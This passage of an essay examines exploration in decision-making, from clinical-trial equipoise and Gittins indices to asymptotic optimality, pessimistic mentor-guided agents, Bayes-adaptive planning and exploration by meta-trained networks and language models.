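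Patients might accept the plan in advance. Someone who knew he would be one of the doctor's four patients, but not which one, would have a 60.8% chance of a cure under the best plan and 60% without it. He would have reason to agree to the plan, even though he would regret it if he turned out to be first. This argument is weaker for a patient who already knows his place in the order. There may also be fewer informed volunteers than there appear to be. *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* describes the "therapeutic misconception", in which some participants believe that a trial is meant to improve their own outcomes.

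The usual defence of randomised trials is *equipoise*, genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. If a doctor has no reason to prefer either treatment, she wrongs nobody by choosing at random. *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?* traces one version of this idea to Shaw and Chalmers, who argued in 1970 that a doctor may offer patients a place in a trial only when she is uncertain which treatment is better.

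Equipoise in the strictest sense means that both treatments have the same expected success rate. The doctor can then learn from treating the first patient at no expected loss to that patient, so Good's theorem applies. But the doctor in the two-treatment example isn't in equipoise in this sense, because her expected success rate is 0.6 for the known treatment and 0.5 for the new one.

The ethicist Benjamin Freedman proposed a looser version in 1987 that requires only that the expert community disagree. The doctor could then enrol her patient despite her own preference. This may satisfy a professional duty, but it doesn't change the expected loss. For an evidence-relative consequentialist, the disagreement of other experts matters only as evidence that the doctor's estimates are wrong.

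Equipoise can also weaken during a trial. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* observes that equal randomisation makes sense at the start but becomes harder to defend as the data begin to favour one treatment. James Ware, who reported the second ECMO trial, worried about continuing to randomise infants when the evidence strongly favoured one treatment. According to the equipoise paper, he chose an adaptive design for that reason, although he accepted that a trial with concurrent controls would have given stronger evidence.

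A Bayes-adaptive doctor may go on experimenting well after that point. Suppose she has 100 patients and the new treatment doesn't cure the first. She still gives it to the second, although she now estimates his chance of a cure at one in three and the known treatment would give him a 0.6 chance. She does this because what she learns may help the 98 patients still to come, but she can't justify it to the second patient by appealing to equipoise.

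## Whether an agent may rightly stop learning while it could still be wrong

A doctor with 100 patients tries the new treatment again after it fails on the first patient. Some Bayes-adaptive doctors give up after one failure and never find out whether that was a mistake. Suppose patients arrive in an endless stream, and the doctor values each cure at 0.9 times a cure one patient earlier. As before, the known treatment cures 60% of patients, and she has a uniform prior over the new treatment's success rate.

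Her best policy is always to use the treatment with the highest Gittins index, as Chakravorty and Mahajan explain for clinical trials in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation* (2014). The known treatment's index is 0.6 and the new one's is about 0.703, so she gives the first patient the new treatment. If it fails, its index drops to about 0.500 and she returns to the known treatment. She then learns nothing more about the new treatment, so its index stays the same and she never uses it again.

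The probability that the new treatment is better but fails in the first trial is the integral of 1 − θ from 0.6 to 1, which is 0.08. Her prior gives the new treatment a 40% chance of being better, so she drops it after one patient in a fifth of the cases where it is better. She also drops it after one cure followed by two failures, which raises the total risk of wrongly giving it up to at least 0.095.

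Katehakis and Derman (1985), in *Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules In Clinical Trials*, published tables that confirm these indices. They calculate the most cures a doctor could expect if, whenever the results disappointed her, she could swap the treatment for a fresh one with the same starting record. For a discount factor of 0.9, the entries are 7.028 for an untried treatment and 5.001 after one failure. These are totals over an endless discounted stream, so multiplying them by 1 − 0.9 gives the index per patient. The same conversion for their other discount factors gives:

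| Results with the new treatment | Index, discount 0.5 | Index, discount 0.75 | Index, discount 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 0.559 | 0.621 | 0.703 |
| one failure | 0.376 | 0.426 | 0.500 |
| one cure, one failure | 0.536 | 0.576 | 0.635 |
| one cure, two failures | 0.430 | 0.464 | 0.516 |

The doctor uses the new treatment only while its index is above 0.6. With a discount factor of 0.5 she never tries it, and with 0.75 she stops if it fails in either of the first two patients.

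### Incomplete learning

*The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) calls learning *complete* if an agent with infinitely many rounds is certain to identify the better option. The doctor's learning is incomplete. Economists have known since the 1970s that incomplete learning is normal for an agent that discounts the future.

In Rothschild (1974), *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, a seller chooses among a finite number of prices without knowing how likely customers are to buy at each. A seller who prices optimally may still never discover the most profitable price. Two shops with the same customers and the same prior can therefore settle on different prices, although neither has made a mistake. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, analyse a general class of bandits in which the Gittins policy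 is optimal, and attribute the incomplete learning to discounting. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, cover a wider range of control problems. They show that under general conditions the agent's beliefs converge, but not necessarily to the truth. Complete learning is optimal in some of their cases and not in others.

These results depend on how much one option reveals about another. Suppose the doctor knows that one treatment cures 70% of patients and the other 40%, but not which is which. Each patient's outcome is then evidence about both treatments, and a proof from 1956 shows that even a greedy doctor will learn which one is better.

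They also depend on the discount factor. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem* describes a 1981 result by Kelly that, under a technical condition on the prior, the Gittins policy becomes a simple rule as the discount factor approaches 1. The rule is to use the treatment with the fewest failures so far and break ties in favour of the one with more cures. Any treatment that sometimes fails will eventually fall behind under this rule, so the doctor keeps coming back to both and learns completely. With a discount factor below 1, she starts out close to the rule, gradually departs from it, and ends up always using the same treatment.

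Complete learning doesn't guarantee that patients are treated well, though. If the cure rates are 70% and 40% and the doctor follows the fewest-failures rule forever, a third of her patients get the worse treatment. She cures 60% of all her patients, even though her records leave no doubt about which treatment is better.

*A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019) shows that, for normally distributed rewards, a very patient Bayesian also behaves much like an optimist. With a discount factor γ close to 1, an option's Gittins index is close to the γ-quantile of the posterior for its mean, so with γ = 0.99 it is roughly the value that the agent is 99% sure the mean does not exceed. But this quantile doesn't change while the agent uses other options, so the Bayesian can abandon an option for good. UCB1 never does, because an option's bonus keeps rising while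 it goes unused.

### Kolter and Ng's negative result

Computer scientists often require more than eventual learning. The *PAC-MDP* standard (for "probably approximately correct") requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's expected reward over the next H steps is within ε of the best achievable on all but a limited number of steps. That number may grow only polynomially in H, 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem. R-MAX meets a standard of this kind.

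The doctor doesn't meet this standard. Suppose the new treatment cures 80% of patients. It fails the first patient with probability 0.2, and if it does, her cure rate is permanently 20 percentage points lower than it could be. To meet the standard, she would have to be able to reduce the probability of this permanent loss to any δ, however small.

Kolter and Ng (2009) prove in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time* that this is a general problem. For any agent whose exploration bonus after n tries is at most β/n^p, with p greater than ½, there is an environment where, with probability above 0.15, the agent falls short of the best policy by a fixed amount on an unlimited number of steps.

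Their proof uses a bandit with two options. One gives a reward of 1 with probability ¾, which the agent doesn't know, and the other gives a known reward slightly below ¾. After n tries, the typical error in the agent's average for the unknown option is about 0.43/√n. A bonus of β/n shrinks faster than that, so it eventually becomes too small to make up for ordinary bad luck. With β = 1, this happens after 22 tries. There is then a more than 15% chance that the unknown option's average plus its bonus is more than 0.045 below ¾. If the known option's reward is higher than this score, the agent switches to it and never goes back.

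Kolter and Ng conclude that Bayes-optimal agents fail the standard too. Once an agent has n observations of an action, real or imaginary, one more can change its predicted probabilities by at most 2/(n + 1) in total. The most it can expect to gain from learning therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n. UCB1's bonus shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, which is just slow enough to meet the standard.

They don't treat this as a flaw in Bayesian agents. An agent that maximises reward over H steps has no reason to explore if the results can't help within those H steps. They also call their example fairly extreme and point out that the loss in it is small.

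### Guarantees in general environments

Polynomial bounds are unachievable when the environment could be any computer program, so researchers use the weaker standard of *asymptotic optimality*. Let V* be the highest expected discounted return available from the agent's present situation, and V the expected discounted return of its own policy, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent is *strongly* asymptotically optimal if V* − V tends to 0 with probability 1 in every environment of the class, and *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the average of V* − V over time does. On an ordinary bandit, UCB1 meets the weak standard but not the strong one, because it never entirely stops returning to the worse arm.

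AIXI doesn't meet even the weak version. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* credits Laurent Orseau with proving, in papers from 2010 and 2013, that the Bayes-optimal agent is not asymptotically optimal across all computable environments. The dogmatic prior would also prevent AIXI from learning, but an agent can stop exploring even under a reasonable prior.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with a simplified version of AIXI. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step i, and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability ½ to the hypothesis that the second action's reward stays at 0 forever, and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each i ≥ 0. Its discount factor is 0.9.

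At the start, one try of the uncertain action is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875 per step, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent explores. But suppose it tries the action at step 100 and gets 0. The probability that the change never comes is now 102/103, and another try is worth at most

102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 = 0.455,

which is less than 0.5. The same is true after any later failure, so the agent tries the action only finitely often. If the change comes after the last try, it collects 0.5 for ever when it could have had 1.

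Other agents do meet the standard, such as a Thompson sampling agent that acts on each environment it draws for longer and longer stretches. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that this agent's expected shortfall tends to 0 in any environment of a countable class. Roughly, the posterior probability of the true environment never falls to 0, so the agent keeps drawing it. The agent also eventually draws any false hypothesis that predicts something better, and then finds out that it is false. In the medical example, after one failure, a doctor who uses Thompson sampling still gives the next patient the new treatment with probability 0.16, so she can't be stuck with the known treatment for ever.

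BayesExp explores whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold, which it lowers over time. A similar agent, Inq, explores with a probability that depends on the expected information gain, and it meets the strong standard when the discount factor is constant. Both agents' priors leave only a finite amount of information to gain, so their exploration dies out.

Simpler methods do less well. Optimistic agents are asymptotically optimal only in narrower classes, such as the finite deterministic class that Sunehag and Hutter study. Epsilon-greedy can miss rare opportunities even if it never stops exploring. Suppose it explores at step t with probability 1/t, and something important is visible only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The expected number of those steps at which it explores is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1.

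### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can defend the doctor who stops by calculating the value of a second trial. After one failure, the new treatment has a 1/3 chance of curing the next patient, so using it sacrifices 0.6 − 0.333 = 0.267 expected cures. If that trial revealed the treatment's exact success rate, it would add 0.0213 expected cures for each later patient. With a discount factor of 0.9, all later patients together count as much as nine immediate ones, so the information is worth at most 0.192 expected cures. The doctor is right to stop, even though she knows there is still a 16% chance that the new treatment is better, because a second trial would lose more expected cures than it would gain.

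Asymptotic optimality concerns only what the agent does in the end, in every environment on the list, however improbable the environment and however much the agent loses along the way. It puts no limit on mistakes over a finite period, so a doctor could prescribe the worst treatment she knows to her first billion patients and still be asymptotically optimal if she followed Thompson sampling afterwards.

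If each act is judged by its expected consequences, putting off a trial doesn't make it right. Defenders of the guarantee might say that delay makes the expected loss very small. If the doctor puts off the next trial until the hundred-and-first patient, discounting reduces the loss, as seen from the first patient, to about seven millionths of a cure. If she spaces her trials further and further apart, she can meet the weak standard with almost no discounted loss. But the trial still cuts the hundred-and-first patient's chance of a cure by 0.267, and when he arrives the doctor's calculation is exactly what it was for the second patient.

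The Bayesian reply depends heavily on the discount factor. If 0.9 means there is a 10% chance after each patient that no more will come, the doctor can expect only nine later patients, and it makes sense to stop learning. If the patients never stop coming and she cares less about later ones, a consequentialist who counts everyone equally should reject the discounting.

Without discounting, the total number of cures is infinite whatever she does, but she can compare long-run averages. If she returns permanently to the known treatment after one failure, she cures 60% of patients. If she keeps testing, but ever more rarely, she can expect to cure about 62.1% in the long run, because she will eventually use whichever treatment is better. Expected value and the guarantee then agree. One drawback is that a long-run average gives no weight to any finite number of early failures.

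### A button that cannot be unpressed

Discounting doesn't explain every disagreement between the two standards. Suppose an agent has an option that gives a reward of 0.6 per step, and a button it has never tried. With probability q, pressing the button gives a reward of 1 per step forever. Otherwise it gives 0 per step forever, whatever the agent does afterwards.

Pressing has an expected value of q per step, so an agent that maximises expected value presses only if q is above 0.6, with or without discounting. The agent learns which kind of button it was, but the information has no value because the agent has no later choice in which to use it.

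An agent with the guarantee must eventually press the button, even if q is 0.1. If it never pressed, it would fall 0.4 short at every step in the world where the button is good, and the guarantee covers that world however improbable it is. Nine times out of ten, pressing leaves the agent with nothing for the rest of time. This doesn't violate the guarantee, because V* is the best return available from where the agent now is. Once it is in the trap, every policy earns 0, so, as Cohen and colleagues note, the trapped agent is acting optimally.

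An optimistic agent presses at once. A Thompson sampling agent draws the good hypothesis with probability 0.1 at the start of each stretch, so the chance that it hasn't pressed after 22 stretches is below 10%.

Regret, which compares the agent with the best policy from the start, counts falling into the trap as a loss. But no agent can keep regret low in both worlds. An agent that presses the button loses 0.6 a step if the button is bad, and one that doesn't press loses 0.4 a step if it is good. This is why the proof that Thompson sampling's regret grows more slowly than time assumes that the agent can always recover from its mistakes.

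The guarantee also doesn't depend on how bad the trap is. If a bad button gave a reward of -5 a step instead of 0, an expected-value maximiser would press only if q were above about 0.93. A learner that meets the guarantee would still have to press at q = 0.1, since no policy could do better once it was in the trap. An evidence-relative consequentialist can't accept a rule that depends on neither the probability of a disaster nor its severity.

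### Curiosity and the cat

Cohen and colleagues prove that something like this happens to every strongly asymptotically optimal agent in almost any dangerous environment. They assume that no course of action in the agent's actual environment brings near-maximal reward for ever (the No Heaven assumption). They then show that, with probability 1, any event E either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to bring it about with more than a negligible probability. If E is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome "incapacitated", because an advanced agent in the real world could hardly be unable to destroy itself without having lost most of its other abilities.

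The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose the agent repeatedly has the chance to do something but does it only finitely often, say seven times. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the real one until the eighth time, and then gives maximal reward for ever. The agent can't tell the two apart, and it has to do well in both, so it must try an eighth time. By the same argument, it must try everything infinitely often.
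2. If destruction stays accessible, one of the things it tries has at least some fixed chance ε of destroying it. After n separate tries its chance of survival is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which tends to 0. With ε at 1%, it is below 50% after 69 tries and below 1% after 500.

A slightly weaker version of the theorem holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq have the same outcome even without the No Heaven assumption.

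One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out for the rest of his life. An asymptotically optimal agent in his place would have had to jump. Cohen and colleagues therefore say it "seems like reasonable behavior" for AIXI to decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk.

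The theorem doesn't specify when an agent will come to harm, so the agent might function well for a very long time first. It also applies only to agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance. A doctor who already knows that a treatment can't affect later patients doesn't have to test bizarre possibilities, and in an ordinary bandit problem she can have the guarantee without that danger. An agent that knows very little has no such assurance.

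### Pessimistic agents

A pessimistic agent does the opposite, judging actions by the worst case among the hypotheses it still takes seriously. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) constructs such an agent, which learns with the help of a mentor. By making the agent pessimistic enough, its designer can make it as likely as they want that the agent never causes an unprecedented event of a chosen level of complexity. The designer doesn't have to define which events are bad. The paper sums this up as "pessimists respect precedent", and also proves that the agent does at least as well as its mentor.

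The mentor keeps such an agent from being useless. Without one, a thoroughly pessimistic agent never tries the new treatment, because it might cure nobody. Cohen and colleagues' own agent, Mentee, also relies on a mentor, but otherwise maximises expected reward under its beliefs. Mentee lets the mentor choose instead of exploring for itself, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control tends to 0. In a simple simulated environment with a trap, it outperformed both its mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents.

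This protects the agent only as far as the mentor can be trusted not to press the button. It also requires someone who can act in the agent's place, and the child thinking about flying had no such person.

In the button example without a mentor, the three policies have these expected rewards per step once the guaranteed learner has pressed:

| Policy | q = 0.1 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected value | 0.6 | 0.9 |
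| Guarantee the best option in the end | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Avoid the worst case | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The pessimist leaves the button alone at q = 0.9 if it still takes the bad hypothesis seriously. It then gives up a third of the reward it could expect, because of a hypothesis that is one-ninth as likely as the alternative on its own evidence.

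## Whether a standard no machine can compute can judge the rules machines run

To maximise expected value in the button example, an agent only has to compare q with 0.6. Most problems are far harder, because the agent would have to plan through every belief it might come to hold. That can take more computation than anyone could ever do, and AIXI can't be computed exactly even in principle. Engineers therefore build agents that follow rules that need less computation, such as UCB1 or Thompson sampling. This raises the question of what use expected value is as a standard for agents that can't calculate it.

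### How hard the planning is

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) summarises what computer scientists have proved about planning. If an agent knows the rules of a Markov decision process, a computer can find the best policy in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. If part of the state is hidden, even deciding whether some policy has an expected value above a given threshold is *PSPACE-complete*. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time, and few researchers expect anyone to find a fast method for such problems. *Bayes-CPACE* (2018) adds that with an unlimited horizon the problem is undecidable, which means that no program can give the right answer in every case.

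For a Bayes-adaptive agent, the hidden state is how its environment works, which never changes. Leike and Hutter cite a proof that the threshold question remains PSPACE-complete even when, as here, no action can alter the hidden state. All these results concern the worst case, and a particular problem can still be easy.

Most of the difficulty comes from the number of possible beliefs. *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (Arumugam and Singh, 2022) studies an agent that has a finite list of candidate environments and rounds its probabilities so that the number of possible beliefs is finite. The computation needed for backward induction then grows in proportion to the number of combinations of physical state and belief. With ten candidates and probabilities rounded to whole percentage points, each physical state can be combined with about four trillion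 beliefs.

They point out that a long horizon need not make planning hard. If the first action reveals which environment is real, the agent can plan for that environment alone from then on. They define the *information horizon* as the largest number of steps an agent might need to remove all its uncertainty, and show that planning can stop there. This result doesn't help the doctor with two treatments, because no number of patients would make her certain of the new treatment's exact cure rate.

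AIXI is in a worse position, because Leike and Hutter prove that it isn't even *limit computable*. A quantity is limit computable if a program can keep revising its answer until it settles on the right one, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. They think an ideal agent must meet at least this standard to be any use in guiding research. One reason AIXI fails is that two actions may have exactly the same expected value, which is hard to establish. Another is that the original definition, with an unlimited future, counts only histories in which the agent survives forever. A version that defines value one step at a time, and accepts any action within a small margin of the best, is limit computable.

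### Why independent options are easier

Bandits with independent arms are the main exception. Suppose a doctor has ten unknown treatments and wants to plan for every record of cures and failures she might have after treating up to 99 patients. There are about 2.5 × 10²² such records. If she discounts later patients at a constant rate, Gittins's theorem lets her consider each treatment separately, and a single treatment has only 5,050 possible records. She can calculate an index for each of these records, then look up ten indices before each patient, one for each treatment.

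This works because using one treatment tells her nothing about the others and doesn't change them. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) studies a version of the index for a fixed number of rounds. For normally distributed rewards, an arm's index depends only on the arm's posterior mean and variance and the number of rounds left. This version is equally easy to look up, but Gittins's theorem no longer guarantees that following it is best.

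The index also shows promise in some problems that the theorem doesn't cover. *The Gittins Index* (2025) gives the examples of Bayesian optimisation, which looks for the best settings of something that takes a lot of time or money to test, and scheduling jobs so that few of them wait very long.

### Criterion of rightness and decision procedure

Long before anyone built a learning machine, critics of utilitarianism made a similar objection, that nobody could calculate all the consequences of an act before doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with a distinction that Eugene Bales drew in 1971. A *criterion of rightness* states what makes an act right, while a *decision procedure* is a method for choosing acts. Most consequentialists offer their principle only as a criterion. Bentham didn't expect people to follow his calculus "strictly" before every moral judgment.

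The encyclopedia compares this to investing. Total return is the criterion of a good investment, but an investor may do best by buying an index fund and never trying to predict returns. Similarly, if people who try to calculate consequences often make serious mistakes, a consequentialist should tell them not to calculate. In 1984, Peter Railton made a related point about the "sophisticated consequentialist", who is committed to living in the way that does the most good but not to deciding by calculation. Someone who helps a friend out of affection may do more good than someone who first works out whether helping is best.

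The distinction is harder for evidence-relative consequentialists to rely on. If actual consequences make acts right, nobody expects an agent to know which acts are right. But the drug case supports the evidence-relative view because Jill can act on her evidence but not on facts hidden from her. An expected value that nobody can compute is hidden from her too. Smith's case of Harry, who can't work out the probabilities that his evidence supports, raises the same problem on a smaller scale.

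The best answer seems to be that choosing a procedure is itself an act. A hospital that adopts a rule for allocating treatments, or an engineer who programs one into a machine, has evidence from proofs, simulations and past use about how well different rules do. According to the encyclopedia, a criterion still matters to people who don't apply it directly because they can use it to choose among procedures and improve them. An engineer can find good evidence that one rule has a higher expected value than another without computing the best policy.

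### What exact planning is worth

The doctor with four patients shows how this comparison works when planning has a cost.

| Rule | Expected cures | Loss compared with the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan | 2.433 | 0 |
| Known treatment throughout | 2.400 | 0.033 |
| Thompson sampling | 2.33 | 0.10 |
| UCB1 | 2.00 | 0.43 |

If finding the best plan delays treatment enough to lose more than a thirtieth of a cure, the doctor should use the known treatment throughout, which takes no planning. Her first prescription then differs from the one a perfect calculator would choose, but she has used the best procedure available to her.

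With a million patients, UCB1 does much better. If the new treatment's cure rate is Δ below the known treatment's 0.6, UCB1 gives it to about 2 ln N / Δ² patients and so loses about 2 ln N / Δ cures. Averaged over her uniform prior, the loss is about 145 cures out of the 680,000 she would expect if she knew from the start which treatment was better. No plan can average more than that, so exact planning could save at most about 145 cures. Exact planning would also have to cover half a trillion possible records, while UCB1 needs only one short formula per patient.

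The obvious alternatives that need little computation do worse than UCB1. A doctor who never tries the new treatment loses 80,000 expected cures. One who tests it on a fixed number of patients and then commits to one treatment loses about 290, even if she tests it on the best number of patients, roughly 800. So evidence-relative consequentialism can recommend UCB1 over all of these procedures if exact planning would mean losing more than 145 cures. This is true even though UCB1 would still give a sixteenth patient the new treatment after 15 straight failures, which isn't worthwhile even with a million patients to come.

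### Whether this excuses every rule

If limits on computation can justify UCB1, they might seem to justify any rule, because a designer could say that a better one would have taken too much computation to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a similar worry about consequentialism in general. Some philosophers argue that any plausible moral theory can be represented as a form of consequentialism, in which case the label means little.

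However heavily we count computation, though, it can't excuse a rule that does worse than one that needs less of it. With four patients, UCB1 produces 0.4 fewer expected cures than giving them all the known treatment, which needs no computation.

A rule should also be compared with improved versions of itself. By the same rough calculation as before, halving UCB1's bonus would cut the loss over a million patients from about 145 cures to about 40 (ignoring a slightly higher risk of neglecting a good treatment). The halved bonus is just as easy to compute, so a designer who knows about it has no reason to keep the full one. It is also easy to add an instruction to give the last patient the treatment with the higher posterior mean, so the difficulty of planning doesn't excuse someone who follows UCB1 even when they know the next patient is the last.

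The criterion also continues to apply to single choices. A doctor may be right to adopt a rule and still act wrongly when it leads her to give a treatment that her evidence counts against. If her evidence gives her no easy way to tell these choices from the others, she isn't to blame for them, but they remain wrong even though a good procedure produced them.

In practice, a designer choosing a procedure can stop when further comparison is likely to take more effort than it is worth, so the choice need not require an endless series of procedures for choosing procedures. The judgment about when to stop is also uncertain, but one comparison can serve millions of later choices, which justifies spending much more effort on it than on any one of them.

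### How close bonuses come to the best policy

Some rules that take little compute closely resemble the Bayes-optimal policy. One is to rank arms by the γ-quantile of the posterior for each arm's mean, which nearly equals the Gittins index for a very patient agent when rewards are normally distributed. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* proves this by bounding the index with two simpler cases. The index is at most the value the arm would have to an agent that learned its exact mean from one play, and at least the value it would have to an agent that tested it for a fixed number of rounds and then decided once. For a very patient agent, the test takes up a tiny part of the future, so the two bounds converge.

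The quantile can match the index poorly for less patient agents. The theorem doesn't cover cures and failures, but the doctor's indices illustrate the gap. When γ is 0.9, an untried treatment with a uniform prior has a quantile of 0.9 and an exact index of 0.703. After one failure, the quantile is 0.684 and the index is 0.500. If the known treatment cures 60% of patients, a doctor who used the quantile would try the new one again after one failure, although a second trial loses more expected cures than it can gain.

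If rewards are so noisy that a single result reveals almost nothing about an arm, the exact index falls towards the arm's estimated mean, but the quantile doesn't change. The note therefore warns that optimistic rules can waste effort on exploration when rewards are noisy and the horizon is short.

Kolter and Ng proved that Bayes-optimal agents can stop learning too soon to meet the PAC-MDP standard. They also proposed a rule that approximates those agents' behavior with little computation. An agent using it plans as if its average estimates were correct but adds a bonus that shrinks roughly as β/n, where n counts its real and imaginary observations of an action. This matches the rate at which one more observation can change a Bayesian's predictions. They proved that, with high probability, the agent does nearly as well over the next H steps as the Bayes-optimal one, on all but a polynomial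 number of steps. But the bonus is still positive in the last round, so the agent can make the same mistake there as UCB1.

For posterior sampling, as researchers call Thompson sampling in problems with many states, the guarantees usually concern *Bayesian regret*. This is ordinary regret averaged over the agent's prior:

Bayesian regret = E[return with the true environment known] − E[the agent's return].

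The first term is the same whatever the agent does, so the policy with the lowest Bayesian regret also has the highest expected return. A bound on Bayesian regret therefore limits how far an agent can fall short of the Bayes-adaptive plan. In 2013 Ian Osband, Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy proved that the Bayesian regret of posterior sampling grows no faster than τS√(AT), ignoring logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, τ the episode length and T the total number of steps. The average loss per step shrinks towards zero as T grows, but the bound, like UCB1's, is of little use for short runs.

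### Planning by simulation

An agent can also approximate the Bayes-adaptive plan directly. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, introduce BAMCP, which simulates possible futures before every real action. In each simulation the program

1. draws one complete hypothesis about the environment from the agent's posterior,
2. plays out a future under that hypothesis, and
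3. adds the resulting return to the running average for each choice along the way.

The program never has to apply Bayes' rule inside a simulation. If the doctor ran it, each simulation would draw a cure rate uniformly between 0 and 1. High rates produce more cures, so among the simulations in which the first patient recovers, the average rate is 2/3, which is her posterior mean after one cure. Guez and colleagues prove that this holds in general, and that BAMCP's estimates converge to the Bayes-optimal values as the number of simulations grows.

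They allowed each method up to 1.5 seconds of planning per step and tuned the other methods, but not BAMCP, for each task. The table shows the average total reward. In the maze, the agent collects flags and earns a reward when it delivers them.

| Method | Nine-state loop | 5 × 5 grid | 10 × 10 grid | Maze with 264 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMCP | 387.6 | 72.9 | 32.7 | 965 |
| BFS3, another search over beliefs | 382.2 | 66.0 | 10.4 | 241 |
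| SBOSS, which combines sampled models optimistically | 371.5 | 59.3 | 21.8 | 671 |
| Kolter and Ng's bonus | 386.0 | 67.5 | 10.0 | 185 |

Kolter and Ng's bonus nearly matched BAMCP in the loop but earned less than a fifth as much reward in the maze. Its best β also differed in each task. SBOSS performed worse when it drew more models, because it became too optimistic.

Guez and colleagues also checked BAMCP against exact Gittins indices, using a choice between a certain reward of 0.5 and an uncertain arm. BAMCP was slowest to find the right choice when the two were almost equally good. In one such case, the values were 10.088 and 10.084, so the wrong choice would have been worse by only 0.004.

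BAMCP uses an optimistic bonus much like UCB1's to decide which futures to simulate. Simulated trials involve no real patients, so optimism there doesn't give up any reward. When the simulations end, the program takes the action with the highest estimated expected return, without adding a bonus.

*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) notes that BAMCP's convergence proof applies only in the limit of unlimited simulations, but adds that BAMCP has come close to the best published results in a range of environments. BAMCP's performance also depends on its prior. On an infinite grid where some rows and columns contain more rewards than others, it collected less reward when Guez and colleagues swapped the prior's row and column parameters.

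### Agents trained to explore

Designers can get close to the Bayes-optimal policy without programming a bonus or a search. In *meta-training*, they train a neural network with a memory on many short tasks drawn from some distribution. They then fix its weights, so on a new task it can adapt only through its memory of what has happened so far.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested this on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, all with known optimal solutions and episodes of 20 steps. On the bandits, they trained networks to maximise discounted reward and compared them with an agent that always follows the Gittins index. Ten separately trained networks earned almost the same rewards as that agent over 500 episodes per task. In an illustrative test, a network trained on 20-step episodes also performed well on 30-step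 episodes.

Mikulik and colleagues then compared the networks' internal states with the counts that the optimal agent keeps. They could accurately translate the networks' states into the optimal agent's, but the reverse translation was sometimes poor, probably because the networks kept unnecessary details, such as whether a coin showed heads-tails-heads or tails-heads-heads.

The distribution of training tasks serves as the network's prior. A network trained on treatments with uniformly distributed cure rates will explore as a doctor with a uniform prior should, even if the evidence about real treatments supports a different prior. Its choices are right on the evidence-relative view only if the training distribution fits that evidence. Mikulik and colleagues warn that on harder tasks training may not find the optimal policy, or the network may be unable to represent it. *Beyond Bayes-optimality*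 (2022) notes that agents trained this way also ignore risk and treat unfamiliar situations as if they knew the probabilities. It proposes training methods that make agents respond to risk and to unknown probabilities.

### Exploration during training and afterwards

Meta-training involves two kinds of exploration. During training, the designers' algorithm makes the network try various actions and strengthens those that lead to more reward. After training, the network may choose an unfamiliar arm because of what it has seen in the current task.

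Suppose designers train a network on the two-treatment problem with three patients per episode. If training succeeds, the network will never try the new treatment, because the best plan for three patients doesn't. With four patients per episode, it will give the new treatment to the first patient. In both cases the training algorithm has to try the new treatment many times to find the best plan, so extensive exploration during training can produce a greedy policy. A training run that explores too little may miss the value of testing and produce a greedy network even for the four-patient problem.

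An evidence-relative consequentialist should judge the designers' exploration in training separately from the finished system's exploration, because doing the first well doesn't show that the system does the second well. The designers choose how to explore based on their evidence about computing costs and the finished system's uses, and failed trials in a simulation may harm nobody. The finished system's choices affect real people, and the relevant evidence includes its record of the present task.

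The distinction also applies to language models that solve problems by writing out their reasoning. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* adds a bonus for rare answers during training. *Beyond Markovian* (2025) applies Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning to such models, aiming for "reflective exploration". A Bayes-adaptive objective values a step in the reasoning partly for what it reveals. Suppose exactly one of two methods solves a problem, and a model gives the first a 60% chance of being the right one and the second 40%. If the model can complete only one method, committing to the first succeeds 60% of the time. If it also has room for a quick check on a small case that shows which method works, checking first always succeeds. A model trained towards that objective should learn to make such checks within a single answer, even after training has ended.

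### Language models as explorers

General-purpose language models have had no comparable training on bandits, and they often explore badly. In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) therefore built an exploration rule, posterior sampling, into the agent's design, using three language models to carry it out. One describes in words the agent's current knowledge and uncertainty, another writes a hypothesis that fits the description, and the last acts as if that hypothesis were true.

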